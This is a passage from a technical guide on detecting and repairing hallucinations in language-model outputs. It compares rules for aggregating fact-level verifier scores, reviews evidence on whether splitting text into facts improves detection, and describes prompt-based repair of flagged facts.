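Suppose a verifier gives the Mill Bridge facts support scores of 0.97 for the approval (F1), 0.95 for the month (F2), 0.03 for the £3 million (F3) and 0.10 for the complaints (F4). The table shows the results of applying the common rules to these scores and to those of a longer invented text, in which nine facts score 0.95 and one scores 0.03.

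| Rule | Question it answers | Mill Bridge | Ten facts, one bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any fact scores below 0.5 | Is anything wrong? | Flagged | Flagged |
| Minimum | How weak is the weakest fact? | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Product | How likely is it that every fact has support? | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Harmonic mean | How good is the text overall, with a heavy penalty for weak facts? | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Geometric mean | The same, with a lighter penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 |
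| Mean | How strong is the support on average? | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Share of facts scoring at least 0.5 | How much of the text has support? | 0.50 | 0.90 |

### Is anything wrong, or how much?

GraphEval (Sansford and colleagues) flags a text if any triple has a hallucination probability above 0.5, which is equivalent to thresholding the minimum support score. Saving that minimum along with the verdict takes no extra effort and lets the user change the threshold later.

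RT4CHART applies a strict rule to labels instead of scores. Yu and colleagues label an answer "contradicted" if any fact is contradicted. If no fact is contradicted but at least one lacks evidence, the answer doesn't count as fully supported. Mill Bridge is labeled contradicted because of F3, and that overall label doesn't show that F4 has a different problem.

ACUEval, from Wan and colleagues, takes the mean of the fact scores. For Mill Bridge, this is close to the share of supported facts, but the two can differ. If four facts each score 0.6 and all count as supported, the share is 1 but the mean is 0.6.

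Either number can hide a serious error. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, gives the example of an answer that lists three symptoms of a heart attack correctly and then recommends seeing a therapist, when the patient needs to go to hospital at once. The answer has three supported statements out of four, so it scores 0.75 and passes a threshold of 0.7.

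If the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent, the product of the fact scores is the chance that the source supports every fact in the text. The product shrinks as the text gets longer. In an example from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ten claims with a confidence of 80 per cent each have a product of 11 per cent.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses the harmonic mean with a threshold of 0.5, because the minimum is sensitive to verifier errors. The harmonic mean only partly solves this problem. If the verifier wrongly gives one supported fact in ten a score of 0.03, the harmonic mean drops to 0.23 and the text still fails. If that score were 0.10, the text would just pass, but so would a text with an unsupported fact at the same score.

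Meshkov puts most of these rules into one formula, the *power mean* of the scores s₁ to sₙ:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean is the ordinary mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. A user can therefore make the check stricter or milder by changing p, without running the verifier again.

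Meshkov tested several settings on 172 news summaries that people had rated for consistency on a five-point scale. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.642 at the two strictest settings and 0.667 at the most lenient. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit that reports the plain share of supported statements, reached 0.676, so the more complex scoring did not help here. Strict settings are at a disadvantage in such a test because one unsupported fact takes the score almost to zero, which makes texts with such facts hard to rank against each other. The result is not a reason to avoid strict settings when checking whether a text contains an error.

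All these rules treat facts as equally important. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) describes a claim with four sub-questions, two of which were answered "yes". Counting the answers gave "half-true", but the correct label was "barely true" because the questions did not matter equally. Among the real-world claims in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), 20.3 per cent were false, but only 8.3 per cent of the claims' parts were. Weighting the facts could correct for this, but someone would have to choose the weights, for example by deciding whether a wrong cost is worse than an invented complaint.

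### HallDetect's geometric mean and its cut-off

Oukelmoun and colleagues combine HallDetect's contrastive scores (entailment minus contradiction) into a hallucination score, so here a high number is bad:

H = 1 − (Score(f₁) × … × Score(fₙ))^(1/n) if every score is above 0

H = 1 if any score is 0 or less

The system flags a text when H is at least 0.5, a threshold that the researchers did not tune.

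F3 had a contrastive score of −0.85 in the previous section, so the Mill Bridge output gets H = 1 whatever its other facts score. Suppose the output had not mentioned the cost, and the remaining facts scored 0.96, 0.94 and 0.05. Their product is 0.045, and the cube root of that is 0.36. H is then 0.64, and the text still fails.

The score of 0.05 for F4 is on the high side, though. With the −0.01 from the previous section, F4 alone would trigger the cut-off and force H to 1. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the cut-off as a response to a confidently contradicted claim, but the formula only requires a score of zero or less, which a merely unsupported fact can easily get. The claim about underground parking in their transit example, which scores −0.15, would also trigger it.

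The exact score of an unsupported fact matters even more in longer texts. If nine facts score 0.95 and a tenth, unsupported fact scores −0.01, H is 1. If the unsupported fact scores 0.01 instead, H is 0.40 and the text passes. No NLI model is precise enough to make a difference of 0.02 meaningful. A cut-off somewhat above zero, set on labelled examples, would give both texts the same verdict.

### Partial credit for modifiers

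A share of supported facts depends on what counts as one fact. TriQua, the system that attaches modifiers to triples as qualifiers, counts *fact units*: one for the triple and one for each qualifier. Its overall score is

TriQuaScore = supported fact units / all fact units, after removing duplicates

Suppose a text gives France's population correctly, notes that the figure excludes the overseas departments, and gives the wrong year. Two of these three units have support, so the score is 0.67. Scoring the claim as a whole would give 0.

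Duplicates arise because a qualifier can belong to several triples. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians. TriQua may extract a triple for each trophy and attach "played for: Corinthians" to both, turning three pieces of information into four units. If only the club were wrong, the score would be 0.50 with the duplicate and 0.67 without it.

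On 157 ChatGPT biographies, Liu and colleagues compared the score with the share of facts that human annotators marked as supported. With their largest Qwen model, the average error was 0.082. It rose to 0.085 when they kept the duplicates and to 0.092 when they scored whole claims. The human reference is a share of atomic facts, which favours a metric that counts small units.

A program identifies the incorrect units by searching for the words that the verifier marked as wrong. A short marked text, such as a year, might also match a correct unit.

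### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of supported facts and its errors are independent. A faithful text with n facts gets through a strict rule with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the rule wrongly flags it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Facts in a faithful text | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, makes the same calculation for a study that measures 20 effects of a useless reading app. The study has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false effect. To wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of faithful ten-fact texts, the verifier can wrongly flag only about 0.5 per cent of supported facts. With a threshold that achieves this, it will usually miss more real errors.

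Most texts are faithful, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If 100 of 1,000 ten-fact summaries are unfaithful, the strict rule wrongly flags about 360 of the other 900. Even if it catches all 100 unfaithful ones, nearly four in five flagged summaries are false alarms.

False alarms can also make a checker look better than it is. If a ten-fact text contains one error and the verifier catches 70 per cent of unsupported facts, the strict rule flags the text 81 per cent of the time. The difference arises because in 11 per cent of cases the verifier misses the error but flags a supported fact. A benchmark with one label per text counts these cases as successes.

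The 40 per cent figure assumes that errors on different facts are independent. If the errors were identical, checking ten facts would produce no more false alarms than checking one, and the rate would stay at 5 per cent. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on detecting watermarks in machine-written text, describes the same two extremes for a search that runs several tests. Facts from one text often share a pronoun, a number or a source passage, so their errors should tend to occur together.

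Correlation concentrates the false flags in fewer texts, but the average remains one flag for every two texts. At the extreme, one faithful text in twenty has all ten facts flagged, and a repair program might rewrite the whole text. The actual rate of wrongly flagged texts is easy to measure by counting how many faithful texts in a labelled sample have at least one flagged fact.

In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, researchers looked up each reference in three databases and applied different rules for deciding which to flag to the same results. The choice of rule alone changed the false-alarm rate about fifteenfold. Flagging a reference whenever any one database lacked it did far worse than relying on a consensus.

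Some rejections that look like false alarms are correct. When Liu and colleagues need a yes-or-no verdict, they drop partial credit and reject a claim if any part fails. They examined 50 claims that this rule rejected, even though people had labeled them acceptable and they had passed a check of the whole claim. In 20 cases, TriQua had been too strict or had made a checking mistake. In 23, the claim did contain a flaw, such as an overstatement.

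### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning unless the scores are calibrated. Wan and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on the half of their data set aside for tuning. The threshold has to be tuned for the complete checker, because changing the extractor or aggregation rule changes the scores. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, recommends reporting the calibration procedure and the aggregation rule with every result.

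These invented results show the trade-off for the minimum rule on 100 unfaithful and 100 faithful texts:

| Flag if the minimum is below | Unfaithful texts caught | Faithful texts flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision if one text in ten is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 40 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 82 | 15 | 83.5% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 61 | 4 | 78.5% | 63% |

Balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.20. A hospital might still choose 0.50 and accept the extra reading, while a newsroom with one busy editor might prefer 0.05.

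A threshold can fail on new material. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) used answers from small language models to choose thresholds for six detection methods on one set of questions, then applied them to other sets. Thresholds chosen on a set where 93 per cent of answers were hallucinated had an average F1 of 0.82 on a set where 74 per cent were hallucinated, but only 0.06 on one where 2.5 per cent were.

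Much of that collapse comes from F1 itself. A program that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.85 on the 74 per cent set and 0.05 on the 2.5 per cent set, almost the same as the transferred thresholds. Tuning for F1 where most answers contain errors evidently produces thresholds that flag nearly everything. The fact scores can also be uninformative. In Cherif's NLI model, 74 per cent of them fell between 0.9 and 1, whatever the true label.

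Text length can skew the verdict even within one domain. Longer texts fail more often under the strict rule, while averaging makes a single error count for less in a longer text. If supported facts score 1 and a false one scores 0, one error gives a four-fact text a mean of 0.75 and a twenty-fact text a mean of 0.95, so a threshold of 0.8 catches only the error in the short text. Separate thresholds for short and long outputs are safer when lengths vary a lot.

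### When repair needs its own threshold

Sansford and colleagues use the same threshold, 0.5, to flag a text and to select triples for correction. But a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time in detection, whereas in correction it can damage a correct sentence. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) has a separate category for claims that became wrong through rewriting.

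Suppose 50 of 1,000 facts are unsupported, and the verifier catches 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It sends 35 unsupported facts and about 48 supported ones to repair, so more than half of the edits would be unnecessary. If a stricter threshold catches only half of the unsupported facts but wrongly flags just 0.5 per cent of the supported ones, about 5 of 30 edits would be unnecessary.

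Automatic repair without review therefore calls for stronger evidence than detection does. Facts that fail the detection threshold but not the repair threshold can go to a person for review. A single threshold is more reasonable if the repair model rereads the source and may leave a flagged fact unchanged, or if a person approves every edit.

A system should also use the fact scores, not the overall verdict, to decide whether to repair a text. The ten-fact text in the first table has a mean of 0.86 and would pass most thresholds. A system that repairs only failed texts would then leave its bad fact uncorrected.

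### Scores that reward saying little

The mean and the share of supported facts, like FActScore, favor texts that state only safe facts. If the Mill Bridge output consisted only of "The council approved repairs to Mill Bridge", its share of supported facts would rise from 0.50 to 1. The full corrected sentence, which also gives the month and the right cost, scores no higher.

Padding can also raise the score. Adding four supported but trivial facts would raise the original output from 2 out of 4 to 6 out of 8 without correcting either error. TriQua removes duplicates, which prevents padding by exact repetition but not padding with trivial facts.

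Liu and colleagues use neither SAFE's target number of facts nor the reference fact list from another system, VeriFact, because both involve subjective choices. A simple precaution is to report the counts as well as the share, such as "3 of 3" for the corrected Mill Bridge sentence and "1 of 1" for the short one.

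## Testing a detector, and whether splitting into facts improves it

Splitting an output into facts takes extra time and can introduce errors, so it is worthwhile only if it makes detection more accurate or the results more useful. Published tests have given conflicting results on accuracy, partly because people labelled different things in each test set and some of the labels are wrong.

### What the test sets label

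Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, trace how researchers turned the original labels of many test sets into a simple choice between faithful and unfaithful. These are the sets that matter most here:

| Test set | Texts | What people labelled | A text counts as faithful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles | The whole summary, from 1 to 5 | Every annotator gave it a 5 |
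| QAGS | 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 239 of BBC articles | Each sentence, by three annotators | A majority accepted every sentence |
| AggreFact | Summaries from nine earlier datasets | Varies | Varies |
| TofuEval | Summaries of dialogues, such as meetings | Each sentence | Every sentence is faithful |
| RAGTruth | Texts that models wrote from supplied documents | The whole text and the wrong words in it | Nothing in it is marked as hallucinated |
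| LLM-AggreFact | Claims from eleven datasets, including AggreFact, TofuEval and RAGTruth | Varies | The source supports it fully, not just in part |
| ClearFacts | 1,590 claims, 982 of them from the AggreFact collections | Labels from the original sets, after filtering | The evidence supports it |

The rules for labeling a summary faithful differ even within one collection. AggreFact counts a summary from FRANK as faithful if most annotators found no error in it, but a summary from SummEval only if every annotator gave it the top score. A summary with an error that only one of three annotators noticed could therefore count as faithful if it came from FRANK and unfaithful if it came from SummEval.

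AggreFact includes both SummEval and QAGS, so a detector that does well on all three has not passed three independent tests.

LLM-AggreFact mostly tests detectors on single-sentence claims. Zhang and colleagues found 1,661 items in it with two or more sentences, which is under 6 per cent of its test claims. A high rank on its leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle a long summary.

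Small test sets leave a wide margin of error. QAGS has 235 CNN and Daily Mail summaries, about half of them unfaithful. A balanced accuracy of 70 per cent on these summaries has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 64 to 76 per cent.

### Errors in the labels

Seo, Han and colleagues built ClearFacts (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2025) because wrong and ambiguous labels were distorting comparisons between fact-checking models. Their filtering missed some of these labels. Liu and colleagues reviewed disputed claims from ClearFacts and found flawed ones particularly often in the AggreFact portion, which makes up 62 per cent of the set.

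Zhang and colleagues suspected a more systematic problem, which they call *averaging bias*. A summary is usually defined as unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported, but someone who reads it quickly may accept it because most of it is right.

Five open-weight language models labeled every sentence in four test sets as supported (1) or unsupported (0). The test then compared the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence labels with the human label for the whole summary. For a summary with labels 1, 1 and 0, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If people follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported, their labels should correlate better with the minimum.

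With a perfect judge, the minimum would match strict human labels exactly, a correlation of 1. If a summary has M sentences and the source supports each one independently with probability p, the mean correlates with those labels at

ρ = √( M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)) )

For three sentences and p = 0.8, this is 0.89. Real judges' mistakes affect the minimum more, since one wrongly flagged sentence takes it from 1 to 0. The test is therefore valid only if the judge's error rate is below a limit that depends on the test set.

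The next table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, and the results of a manual check. For that check, Zhang and colleagues found summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged something, then read a sample of the sentences that all five had flagged. DiverSumm contains summaries of longer documents such as government reports, and HaluEval pairs 10,000 reference summaries with unfaithful versions.

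| Test set | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| LLM-AggreFact, other parts | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the limit for the judge's error rate was 17.5 per cent, but every judge's confidence interval extended to 22 per cent or more. In the other parts of LLM-AggreFact, more than half of the sentences Zhang and colleagues checked by hand were unclear or fragments. HaluEval has the clearest gap, but its "faithful" texts are the original reference summaries, so an error in one of them may come from how the set was built,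 not from an annotator who averaged.

The manual check is more convincing. It confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful, so some texts labelled faithful contain errors.

Sentence labels can also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues split 4,903 TofuEval sentences into an average of 4.7 facts each. All five judges flagged at least one fact in 13.9 per cent of the sentences that experts had labelled faithful. Four of a sample of ten of these flagged sentences contained a real error. One of them referred to Resolution 20-0386, where the source has 21-0386.

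When a detector catches the wrong resolution number, the catch is counted as a false alarm, which makes fact-by-fact checking look worse than it is in comparisons with whole-text checking. But the review did not confirm an error in the other six sentences, so checking small facts also produces many alarms that really are false.

### A weak correlation in medicine

A detector that works well on news can work poorly on other kinds of text. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small NLI classifier estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each summary sentence, and the mean of these probabilities was the summary's score. One annotator also rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness.

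The rank correlation between mean entailment and the overall human rating was only 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). For unsupported claims, which the annotator rated as the worst problem, the correlation was −0.06, practically zero.

Williams says that a plausible claim can score well because it does not contradict the trial record. But an NLI model should label such a claim neutral and give it a low entailment probability. The classifier may have failed to handle the trial records. It gave the three models' summaries an average entailment of only 0.16 to 0.25, and a score that is low for nearly everything cannot distinguish the unsupported claims. The human rating also covered omissions, which entailment does not measure.

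The result is still a reason not to rely on small changes in such a score. Williams found that giving the models related research abstracts raised mean entailment by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, the increase was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but it may not correspond to any improvement a doctor would notice.

Williams scored sentences and did not try smaller facts, so the study does not show whether splitting would have helped.

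### Where splitting improved detection

Sansford and colleagues ran three verifiers on whole summaries and then on triples extracted from the same summaries, with the full article as the premise both times. These are the balanced accuracies in per cent, first for whole summaries and then for triples:

| Verifier | SummEval (63 words on average) | QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail (49 words) | QAGS, BBC (18 words) |
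|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The average gain was 6.2 points, with a standard error of 1.3. SummEval dominates this average because it supplies 1,600 of the 2,074 summaries. Splitting made almost no difference on the BBC summaries. Sansford and colleagues suggest that an 18-word summary contains few facts to separate, and that extraction may lose some of the summary's detail.

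Part of the gain may come from the choice of threshold. Sansford and colleagues used 0.5 for both whole summaries and single triples, so a split summary had more chances to exceed it. A lower threshold might also have improved the whole-summary check.

Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning a separate threshold for each method. They tried the same 70-billion-parameter model in four ways:

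| How the model checks a summary | SummEval | LLM-written summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | LLM-written summaries, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole summary one score | 81.1 | 77.0 | 62.8 |
| Splits and checks in a single response | 69.4 | 61.4 | 53.6 |
| Splits first, then checks all facts in one call | 86.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 |
| Splits first, then checks each fact in its own call (ACUEval) | 86.2 | 89.5 | 78.4 |

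The difference between 86.2 and 69.4 per cent on SummEval shows that this model did badly when it had to extract facts and check them in the same response. It doesn't measure the benefit of splitting, since both methods split the summary. That benefit is better measured against the first row, and comes to 5.1 points on SummEval and 12.5 and 15.6 points on the summaries by language models.

Even this comparison changes more than one thing, because the first method asks the model for a rating while ACUEval uses the probability of "Yes". The model also dates from 2023, and a current one would probably do much better on whole summaries.

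The case for HallDetect is weaker. Oukelmoun and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.77 on the CNN and Daily Mail part of QAGS, depending on which language model extracted the facts. The same NLI classifier scored 0.64 when it compared whole summaries with whole articles. But about 52 per cent of these summaries are unfaithful, so a program that flagged every summary would score 0.68.

With that share, the published precision and recall figures can be converted into balanced accuracy:

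| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI on whole texts | 0.833 | 0.517 | 0.64 | 70 |
| HallDetect with Gemma 2 | 0.643 | 0.961 | 0.77 | 69 |
| HallDetect with Mistral | 0.627 | 0.970 | 0.76 | 67 |
| HallDetect with Llama 3.1 | 0.580 | 1.000 | 0.73 | 61 |

HallDetect had high recall, but it also flagged more than half of the faithful summaries. By this measure, it was no better than the whole-text check at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. It may still suit a user who would rather read many false alarms than miss an error.

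On TofuEval, its best F1 was only 0.36, with a precision of 0.22, so more than three in four flagged summaries were false alarms.

Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of splitting the summary from that of dividing the source into chunks. They also did not test MiniCheck, the most similar existing system, and they call that comparison the most important next experiment.

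### Where splitting did not help

*Revisiting Text Decomposition Methods for NLI-based Factuality Scoring of Summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) compared units of text ranging from whole documents to parts of sentences and found that smaller units did not always give better results.

Liu and colleagues, who developed TriQua, have the most recent evidence. They used five current language models to check ClearFacts claims, once as a whole and once with each of three extraction methods. The scores are the average of F1 for supported claims and F1 for unsupported ones, in per cent:

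| Model | Whole claim | TriQua | VeriScore | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| GLM-5 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 76.3 |

Checking the whole claim was best with every model. The reason is clearest for Qwen3.5-122B, which had the widest gap between the whole-claim check and TriQua. Splitting claims into facts caught almost no additional errors, since TriQua caught 96.5 per cent of the unsupported claims and the whole-claim check caught 96.4 per cent. But splitting caused more false alarms. TriQua accepted only 73.4 per cent of the supported claims, compared with 80.8 per cent for the whole-claim check.

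The test favours whole-claim checks in some ways. The claims are short, averaging 21 to 36 tokens (words or parts of words) depending on the subset, and each comes with its evidence. Liu and colleagues note that splitting might help more when a program has to search for evidence, because a small fact makes a more precise query. Their whole-claim prompt also included worked examples, while TriQua's verification prompt has none.

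*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to split summaries and other claims into clause-sized parts. Two small verifiers check the parts that the source addresses directly, and GPT-4o works through those that need inference. The method's balanced accuracy averaged 74.6 per cent on five subsets of LLM-AggreFact. Without splitting, GPT-4o scored 72.6 per cent and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 76.1 per cent.

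In another test, GPT-4o checked all the parts itself, which allows a closer comparison with GPT-4o on unsplit texts. The average was again 72.6 per cent, so splitting brought no overall gain. Accuracy fell on four of the subsets but rose from 74.3 to 83.0 per cent on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia. WiCE has labels for the parts of each claim and counts a claim as supported only if every necessary part is supported. Splitting may work so well there because the labels follow the same strict rule as the detector.

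Oomen and colleagues also had the two small verifiers check every part, and the average dropped to 67.2 per cent. Each verifier alone had scored higher on unsplit texts, at 68.1 and 73.5 per cent.

### When the evidence matches the fact

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tests whether splitting works better if the verifier receives only the evidence relevant to each fact. The researchers took 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news events, along with news articles from the time. A language model split the claims into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the relevant sentences in the articles.

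Qwen3-14B had to decide whether each whole claim was true or false. Its F1 score depended on what else was in the prompt:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence and the correct label | 0.587 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence and the correct label | 0.627 |

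Splitting clearly helped only when the model had both the matching evidence and the correct labels for each part of the claim. With the matching evidence alone, it did slightly worse than with the whole claim. The best result is less impressive than it seems, because the labels give the model most of the answer and a real detector has to predict them.

The researchers also tested this on a smaller set, using labels that Qwen3-14B had predicted itself. F1 was 0.596 when each part came with its matching evidence and 0.434 when the prompt repeated all the evidence for every part. Matching evidence evidently limits the damage from wrong labels. On MMM-Fact, a large fact-checking collection without labels or matched evidence for the parts, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

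These tests check whether a claim is true, using several articles as evidence. Checking faithfulness to a single short article is easier. ACUEval gave the verifier the whole article for every fact and still improved on the whole-summary score, so matching evidence to each fact isn't always necessary. It probably matters more for long sources.

### Why the results differ

Splitting seems to help weaker verifiers more. On the longer summaries in Sansford and colleagues' test, TRUE gained about 10 points from splitting, while TrueTeacher, which was much better on whole summaries, gained 4.3 and 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues report that *Decomposition Dilemmas* also found that splitting can hurt when a strong verifier checks short claims, because extraction mistakes carry through to the verdict.

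Verifier strength does not fully explain how splitting affects accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.5-35B were equally accurate on whole ClearFacts claims, but TriQua lowered the larger model's score by only 0.3 points and the smaller one's by 3.5. Each model extracted the facts as well as checking them, and the larger one was presumably better at working with the separate facts.

Splitting may have failed to improve results on the 18-word summaries and on ClearFacts because the texts were short. But ACUEval, which splits summaries into facts, scored 74.5 per cent on AggreFact's single-sentence BBC summaries, compared with 66.1 per cent when the same model rated them whole. The studies also use different datasets, which vary in subject, writing style and labelling as well as length. A better test would join several short summaries with known labels and check whether the advantage of splitting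 grows.

The extraction method also affects the score. With the same language model, TriQua scored between 2 and 6 points higher than RefChecker on ClearFacts, which is often more than the difference between TriQua and no splitting. Poor results in a paper that tests only plain triples may therefore be due to that format rather than to splitting itself.

Extraction errors explained only four of the 50 disputed TriQua rejections that Liu and colleagues reviewed. Most of the others came from an overly strict verifier or from real flaws that the labels had missed.

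The strict rule for combining facts probably explains much of this, since it makes a detector reject more texts, rightly or wrongly. When the whole-text check misses many errors, as in HallDetect's test, many of the extra rejections are correct. On ClearFacts, the whole-claim check already caught nearly all the errors, so there was little left to gain.

### Making a fair comparison

Anyone deciding whether to split the output into facts can test the detector with and without splitting on a labelled sample of their own texts. Both versions should use the same verifier with the same access to the source, but each needs its own threshold, chosen on separate data. If the system also divides the source into chunks, testing all four combinations (whole or split output, whole or divided source) shows which change affected the results.

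The texts on which only one method is right are the most informative. *McNemar's test*, which *The Alignment Bottleneck* also uses, considers only those. If splitting alone is right on b texts and the whole-text check alone is right on c, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Suppose the methods disagree on 40 of 500 summaries, with b = 26 and c = 14. The statistic is then (26 − 14)² / 40 = 3.6, which is not quite enough to conclude that splitting is better.

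Next, someone should reread those 40 summaries without knowing which method flagged them. If eight of the 14 apparent false alarms turn out to be real errors, b becomes 34 and c becomes 6, and the statistic rises to 19.6. The other 460 summaries do not need rereading for this comparison, because a wrong label there affects both methods equally. With label errors as common as Zhang and colleagues found, rereading could easily decide the result.

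The comparison should also report the share of errors caught and the share of faithful texts flagged. HallDetect's results show that F1 can rise even when a detector flags a much larger share of faithful texts.

### Finding the error within the text

Splitting a claim into facts can show which part is unsupported, even when it does not make the detector more accurate. Oomen and colleagues give the example of a claim that SriLankan Airlines operates only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. The source mentions that the airline abandoned the air taxis but does not describe the rest of the fleet. If the whole sentence were marked "unsupported", an editor would have to find the unsupported part, whereas HalluTree's explanation separates it from the supported part.

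Few of these studies measure how often a detector flags the right fact. Oukelmoun and colleagues, for instance, could not measure this because their test sets don't label individual facts. Wan and colleagues came closest. They took facts that experts had written from reference summaries and had models decide whether another summary contained each one. Their prompted model was right 77 per cent of the time, and a smaller model trained for the task was right 92 per cent of the time. This task is easier than checking faithfulness against a full article, so the rates could be lower in practice.

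A system can get this benefit without splitting every text. On ClearFacts, whole-claim checks caught between 94 and 98 per cent of unsupported claims, depending on the model. For short outputs and a strong verifier, it therefore makes sense to check the whole text first and split only what fails, so that the repair step knows which fact to change. This makes less sense for a small NLI classifier on longer summaries, because the classifier misses many errors and splitting only the summaries it flags cannot recover them.

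## Prompting a language model to repair flagged facts

After the checker flags facts, most current systems prompt a language model to fix the errors without changing the rest of the output. The result depends largely on what the prompt contains and how much of the text the model may change.

### Delete, replace or rewrite

A program can delete the words that state a flagged fact, replace them with text from the source, or have a model rewrite them. Deletion rarely adds a false statement, but it also removes anything correct in the same words. Text copied from the source is accurate but may not fit the surrounding text. A rewrite usually reads best, but the model may make a new mistake.

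The verifier's label is a good guide to the right action. A contradicted fact usually has a correct value in the source, whereas an unsupported one often has none:

| Flagged fact | What the source has | Action |
|---|---|---|
| F3: The repairs to Mill Bridge cost £3 million. | A different value, £2 million | Replace the amount |
| F4: Residents had complained. | Nothing | Delete "after residents complained", including "after" |
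| A fact that is partly right | Support for one part | Rewrite it to keep that part |
| A fact that one passage supports and another contradicts | Two answers | Send it to a person |

*Trustful LLMs* (Zhu and Mandivarapu, 2024) uses a simpler rule in a system that answers customers' questions about Microsoft products. The program extracts triples from both the source and the output. If the subject of an output triple does not occur in the source triples, the program deletes the whole sentence. Otherwise it keeps the triple or uses two of its parts to look up the third. In one example, the original answer lists GoDaddy and Oray as the domain registrars that support all the records Microsoft 365 requires. The corrected answer drops GoDaddy, keeps Oray and adds three other registrars.

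This rule would correct F3, because the repairs and their cost both appear in the source. But residents do not appear there, so the rule would delete the sentence containing F4, which is the only sentence in the Mill Bridge output. The rule can also fail when the subject does appear in the source. If the output had included the claim that the council apologised for a delay, the program would find the council in the source and look for a replacement that doesn't exist.

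A better test is whether the source contains an answer to the question that the fact answers. The Mill Bridge source contains an answer to "How much do the repairs cost?" but not to "Who complained?"

### GraphCorrect: one triple at a time

GraphCorrect, the repair method of Sansford and colleagues, makes two calls to a language model for each flagged triple:

1. **Correct the triple.** The prompt contains the source and the triple. It states that the triple is factually incorrect and asks for a corrected version with three non-empty parts that make sense as a sentence when joined.
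2. **Insert the correction.** The prompt contains the output, the old triple and the new one. It asks the model to replace the old information with the new and to change nothing else.

For F3, the first call should turn (repairs to Mill Bridge, cost, £3 million) into (repairs to Mill Bridge, cost, £2 million). The second call then produces:

> In May the council approved £2 million of repairs to Mill Bridge after residents complained.

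No single call includes both the source and the whole summary. Sansford and colleagues argue that this prevents the model from adding or losing information. During the first call, the model can't change the rest of the summary. The second call doesn't include the source, so the model can't take extra details from it.

The separation also means the model has to correct the triple without the surrounding text. If the council had approved two rounds of repairs, a triple about "the repairs" would not show which round the output referred to, and the model might return the wrong price. Triples therefore need to be self-contained for repair as well as for checking.

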